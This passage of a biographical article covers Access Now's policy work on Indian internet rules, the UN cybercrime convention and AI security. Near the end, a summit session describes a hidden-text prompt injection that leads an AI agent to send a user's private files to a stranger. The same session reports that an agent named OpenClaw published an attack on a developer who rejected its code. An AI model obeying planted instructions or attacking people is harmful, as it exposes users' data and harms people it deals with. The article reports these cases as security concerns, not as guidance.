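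The draft would also extend parts of the oversight system for news publishers to ordinary users who post about news and current affairs. It would let a committee of officials that had previously dealt with complaints take up any matter the ministry referred to it, and would preserve duties under other laws to retain users' data. MeitY described the amendments as "clarificatory and procedural" and said they would improve legal certainty and make its directions easier to enforce.

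Chima and two colleagues, Namrata Maheshwari and Faiz Naeem, signed Access Now's *Submission on the proposed amendments* (2026) on 7 May, so its arguments are partly his own. They argued that the changes were substantive and should go through Parliament, if India made them at all. Advisories are supposed to explain existing law, but Rule 3(4) would make them binding. As an example of the danger, they cited a March 2024 advisory that told companies to get approval before deploying certain AI systems. MeitY withdrew it after widespread concern about its legality. Chima had made much the same argument in his 2008 paper.

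The draft contains some limits that the submission doesn't discuss. Each instruction would have to be in writing, name its legal basis, specify whom it covers and be consistent with the IT Act, so MeitY could not openly use an advisory to create a duty that the Act doesn't support. But MeitY would be the first to judge whether its own advisory met these conditions. A company that disagreed would have to risk losing its legal protection or go to court, so most would probably comply.

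The submission also argued that Rule 3(4) would bypass the Shreya Singhal judgment's limits on takedown demands. Another objection was that the draft had no exemption for satire or commentary, so almost any user who discussed current events could come within its scope. Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026) raised the same concern and called for the draft's withdrawal.

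Earlier amendments had cut the time for removing some content to three hours. Access Now contrasted this with a German law that allowed 24 hours for "manifestly unlawful" posts and still led platforms to remove lawful ones, some of which the courts restored. Dara's study supports the concern, since it found over-compliance even under the 2011 limit of 36 hours.

Access Now also opposed a proposal to require a continuous label on AI-generated visual content. It supported greater awareness among users but considered labels weak evidence of where content came from, because a skilled person can alter them. It criticised the consultation for its short deadlines and for MeitY's decision to keep all responses confidential, and it gave permission to publish its own response.

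The Global Network Initiative, an alliance that includes technology companies and human rights groups, supported Access Now's main objection. Its *GNI Statement on Indias Draft IT Intermediary Guidelines* also called the changes substantive.

In August 2026 an official said MeitY might still bring Rule 3(4) into force, separately from the other amendments, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). In November the government was also considering changes to Section 79 that could make platforms liable for content their algorithms promote, according to Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026). An amendment to the Act would at least have to go through Parliament, as Access Now had wanted for major changes.

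There was more progress on secrecy, another of the submission's complaints. In October the Punjab and Haryana High Court held that when the government sends a platform a notice about a user's posts, the user must receive a copy, according to LiveLaw's *Social Media Users Must Be Given Copy Of Govt Intimation To Intermediary* (2026). MeitY then issued an advisory asking platforms to share such notices with those users, as Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported on 2 December. The advisory doesn't cover orders under Section 69A, so it probably would not have helped the people whose X accounts the government blocked in 2025. Rule 3(4), which Chima opposed, would make this kind of instruction binding, and in this case that would work in users' favour.

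## Cybersecurity and AI policy at Access Now, 2019 to 2026

In 2019 Chima won a Chevening Cybersecurity Fellowship, a British government award, and completed a programme at the Defence Academy of the United Kingdom. He was Access Now's Global Cybersecurity Lead by June 2022, when he used that title to sign an experts' statement published by Access Now (2022). The date he took the role is not on record. He held it alongside his regional post and did not always mention it.

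According to his biography for Singapore International Cyber Week (SICW), his work has included United Nations working groups on how states should behave in cyberspace, the negotiations on a UN cybercrime convention, and meetings of cyber ambassadors that he convened at RightsCon.

### The UN cybercrime convention

The convention was to set out which computer crimes states should punish and how their police forces should share evidence. Chima wanted it to cover only crimes that depend on computers, such as breaking into a system. He feared that a broader or vaguer text would expose journalists, human rights defenders and security researchers to prosecution.

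A security researcher who discovers that a hospital's website leaks patient records has usually looked without the hospital's permission, and a law against unauthorised access can make that a crime. The draft made an exception for authorised testing. In Access Now's *Intervention on Groups 9, 10* (2023), Chima told the negotiators that this exception was too narrow because most research begins without authorisation. He asked them to protect good-faith research and to require proof of criminal intent.

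A good-faith rule is difficult to apply because a thief caught inside a system can also claim to be a researcher. The person's later actions, such as reporting the flaw or selling the data, will often settle the question, but an honest researcher may have to be investigated first.

Chima also defended limits on police powers. Some delegations wanted to delete the words "necessity, legality and proportionality" from Article 24, the article on safeguards for investigations. Under these principles, a power must have a basis in law, the police must need to use it, and the intrusion must not be excessive for its purpose. In Access Now's *Intervention on Group 5* (2023), he argued that human rights law already required all three. He added that removing the words would hamper the police, because states would trust one another less when asked to cooperate.

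He was still dissatisfied a year later. Access Now's *Intervention during 4th meeting of reconvened concluding session* (2024) records him telling delegates on 30 July that "having a bad UN cybercrime treaty is not better than having no treaty". He did not want the convention's legacy to be that it "actually made us more cyber insecure". Even if few states signed, he said, others would cite the text as a standard. The exception for researchers still depended on authorisation, and another clause recognised only research that benefited service providers.

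The committee adopted the text anyway. Chima said on 9 August, in Access Now's *Intervention during 18th meeting of reconvened concluding session* (2024), that he had never seen civil society, security experts and industry "so aligned against a standard that states cheer". He thought the clauses on human rights, personal data and security researchers were inadequate, but he welcomed them and urged states to treat them as a minimum. This change of emphasis was sensible because governments still had to decide whether to ratify the convention and how to write it into their own laws.

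There is less evidence of what he said in the UN's separate talks on state behaviour. His profile lists a statement to the working group in February 2025, but Access Now's *Oral Statement at 10th Session of OEWG on ICTs* (2025) names his colleague Laura O'Brien as the speaker.

### CERT-In's 2022 directions

Chima had an example in India of security rules that could harm the people they were supposed to protect. On 28 April 2022, CERT-In, whose head he had interviewed as a student in 2007, directed companies and government bodies to report cybersecurity incidents within six hours of noticing them. They also had to keep logs of their computer systems in India for 180 days and hand these over with an incident report or when CERT-In ordered it. SFLC.in noted that they had to set their clocks by official time servers as well.

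Another rule required data centres, cloud companies and providers of virtual private networks (VPNs) to record customers' details and keep them for at least five years. A VPN sends a customer's traffic through an encrypted connection and hides their internet address from the sites they visit.

*Internet Impact Brief* (Biyani, Robachevsky and Waghre, 2022) describes the directions as an attempt to close gaps in India's cybersecurity rules. The logs are useful because an attack may go unnoticed for months, and investigators then need old records with accurate times to work out how it happened.

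Chima objected to the customer records. "Unchecked surveillance is a pressing concern in India", he said in comments carried by Telangana Today, and the directions would make it worse. He argued that forcing VPN companies to log information they might not otherwise collect violated the constitutional right to privacy. The records could also create a security problem, because others could steal them or demand access to them.

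The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, criticised the six-hour reporting deadline, pointing out that European data protection law allows 72 hours to report a breach and that small companies would need staff available around the clock. On 1 June, Access Now and other organisations sent a joint letter asking CERT-In to withdraw the directions and consult the public before writing new ones.

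CERT-In clarified that the customer-record rule did not apply to corporate VPNs. This exemption helped businesses but not journalists or activists with ordinary subscriptions. NordVPN, Surfshark and ExpressVPN, three of the best-known providers, removed their servers from India, so investigators probably got few records from them under the rule.

### The 2025 telecom cybersecurity rules

On 24 June 2025, the Department of Telecommunications published draft amendments to its 2024 telecom cybersecurity rules that would extend official powers further. According to SCC Online's *Telecom Cyber Security* (2025), the amendments would create a new class of business, the "telecommunication identifier user entity". The term covers businesses outside the telecom industry that use phone numbers to identify their customers, such as banks and delivery apps.

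The draft also proposed a system for validating mobile numbers. Private companies would pay 3 rupees per request, according to Legality Simplified's *Draft Telecom Cyber Security Amendment Rules 2025* (2025). Anyone buying or selling a used phone would have to check its identification number against a database of tampered and restricted handsets.

The government wanted to strengthen security and reduce telecom fraud, according to The Tribune's *Industry bodies flag concerns over draft telecom cyber security rules* (2025). The digital rights group SFLC.in praised the ministry for addressing cybercrime and identity theft in its *Comments on the Draft Amendments to the Telecommunications (Telecom Cyber Security) Rules* (2025).

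Chima alone signed Access Now's letter of 23 July objecting to the draft. Access Now (2025) argued that the department had no power to regulate the new class of business, which the draft defined as anyone other than a licensed or authorised telecom company, because the parent Act did not reach that far. Industry associations also said the draft went beyond the Act. Access Now also complained that the department had not laid the existing rules before Parliament, which the law required, even though a session had just begun.

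Its other main concern was disconnection. The draft would let the government suspend a phone number without notice or independent review. There is a case for suspending a fraudster's number without notice, since a warning gives the fraudster time to take more money. That reason does not justify permanent disconnection, which the draft also allowed without clear notice. An Indian who loses a phone number may also lose access to a bank account, and a hearing after the initial suspension would not help the fraudster.

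The letter attached Access Now's comments from September 2024 on the original rules. The organisation thought such rules should protect people, and in the comments it used a definition from a working group of the Freedom Online Coalition, a partnership of 41 governments. The definition describes cybersecurity as preserving the availability, confidentiality and integrity of information "so as to enhance the security of persons both online and offline". On this view, a measure that protects a network but leaves its users open to surveillance does not achieve cybersecurity.

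Access Now applied this to traffic data, the record of who contacted whom, when and from where. Such data can reveal a person's home, movements and friendships without anyone reading a message. The 2024 draft let the government collect it for cybersecurity and share it with any central agency doing law enforcement or related work. Access Now wanted a judge to approve each request, and wanted police barred from using the data without a judge's permission. It argued that officials could otherwise use a cybersecurity rule to avoid the procedure for interception orders.

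Access Now also wanted people to hear about breaches that affected them. The draft required telecom companies to inform the government within six hours, but the public would find out only if the government decided disclosure was in the public interest. Access Now proposed a 72-hour limit and mandatory publication. This is probably its most persuasive proposal, because customers cannot change a password or watch for fraud if nobody tells them about the breach.

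The government brought the amendments into law on 22 October 2025. The Department of Telecommunications (2025) said they balanced "innovation, privacy, and national security". A week later it mistakenly published them again instead of a different draft, and withdrew the duplicate in November.

### Comments on India's AI governance report

Access Now raised the same concern about encryption and surveillance when India began to write its AI policy. A subcommittee set up by MeitY published a report on AI governance on 6 January 2025, according to the Centre for Internet & Society. Chima and his colleagues Shruti Narayan and Namrata Maheshwari signed the response that Access Now (2025) submitted in March.

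They strongly supported the report's principles, which included transparency, safety and inclusive innovation, but wanted them backed by firmer duties. They said developers should disclose what kind of data they had used to train a model. The report proposed voluntary commitments to publish such information, but Access Now wanted them to be mandatory for government bodies. It also asked for environmental impact assessments, a way for users and researchers to report errors, and public involvement in a planned database of AI incidents.

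The sharpest disagreement was over deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings made with AI. The report mentioned traceability as a possible remedy. A platform would give each user a unique identifier and track how a file passed between users. Access Now asked the government to exempt end-to-end encrypted services, on which only the sender and recipient can read a message. Tracking every forwarding chain would force these services to change their basic design and give up the privacy people use them for. Access Now suggested better tools for reporting abuse, and provenance records that let a user check where a file came from. Neither would reliably identify the person who first sent a deepfake, which the police would most want to know, but traceability would affect every user in order to find a few offenders.

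MeitY had released its final guidelines by mid-November 2025 (AZB & Partners, *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines*, 2025). They proposed no separate AI law. An article in The Wire said the guidelines relied on existing statutes and voluntary measures such as transparency reports, with new rules only where there were clear gaps.

### The AI-Cyber Nexus

Chima spoke about AI security at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, in a session called "The AI-Cyber Nexus". Access Now arranged the session with Global Partners Digital, another digital policy organisation. It covered the security of large language models and of AI agents, which are programs that use such a model to carry out tasks for someone. Digital Watch's *AI Meets Cybersecurity Trust Governance & Global Security* (2026) has a transcript.

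The organisers used three traditional aims of computer security:

- Confidentiality means keeping information from people who should not see it. Udbhav Tiwari of the messaging service Signal described a web page with hidden white text that tells an AI agent to send a folder of private files to a stranger. The agent may obey because the model does not distinguish the page's text from its user's instructions.
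- Integrity means that information stays accurate and nobody tampers with it. The session also applied the term to public debate. Tiwari said that OpenClaw, a popular agent, had published an attack on a software developer who rejected its code.
- Availability means that a system works when people need it. If a welfare office depends on an AI system that fails, claimants may go without their payments.

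The moderator asked Chima whether governments would act only after AI had its own Chernobyl. He hoped not, but saw a real risk of it. He said too much of the discussion had been about existential dangers such as AI interfering with nuclear facilities, a theme of the first AI summit at Bletchley Park. He considered these concerns valid but was more worried that AI would undo 15 years of work to make the internet and everyday devices safer. He also said that humans had been behind some of OpenClaw's apparently independent behaviour, though the security flaws it exposed were real.

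Chima expected companies and other powerful users to get fixes first, and people who depend on public welfare systems to get them last. He gave no example, but the prediction is plausible, and Tiwari's comments support it. Tiwari doubted that regulation would prevent most of these risks and put more faith in pressure from large customers such as banks, which have an influence over software companies that welfare claimants lack.

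He suggested that it might be necessary to "go slower" and quoted a motto from a sticker on his laptop, "move deliberately and maintain things". He also said that the people who record AI failures and those who record cybersecurity breaches had built systems that do not connect. An AI agent that leaks private files could belong in both, so either register alone would be incomplete.

Chima also warned newcomers to AI diplomacy against ignoring what states had already agreed on cybersecurity. He criticised one company's campaign for a "digital Geneva Convention" because it implied that existing law did not cover cyber operations. The Geneva Conventions apply to such operations in war, but many take place in peacetime, when states rely on other rules. His criticism is more convincing as a point about negotiation than about law, since a state accused of an attack could cite calls for new law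 to argue that it had broken no existing law.

### The archived profile

Access Now (2026) listed Chima as its Global Cybersecurity Lead on its page for the February summit. It has since marked his profile "Archived Bio", which suggests that he has left. Its public pages do not show when or why, or what he did next.
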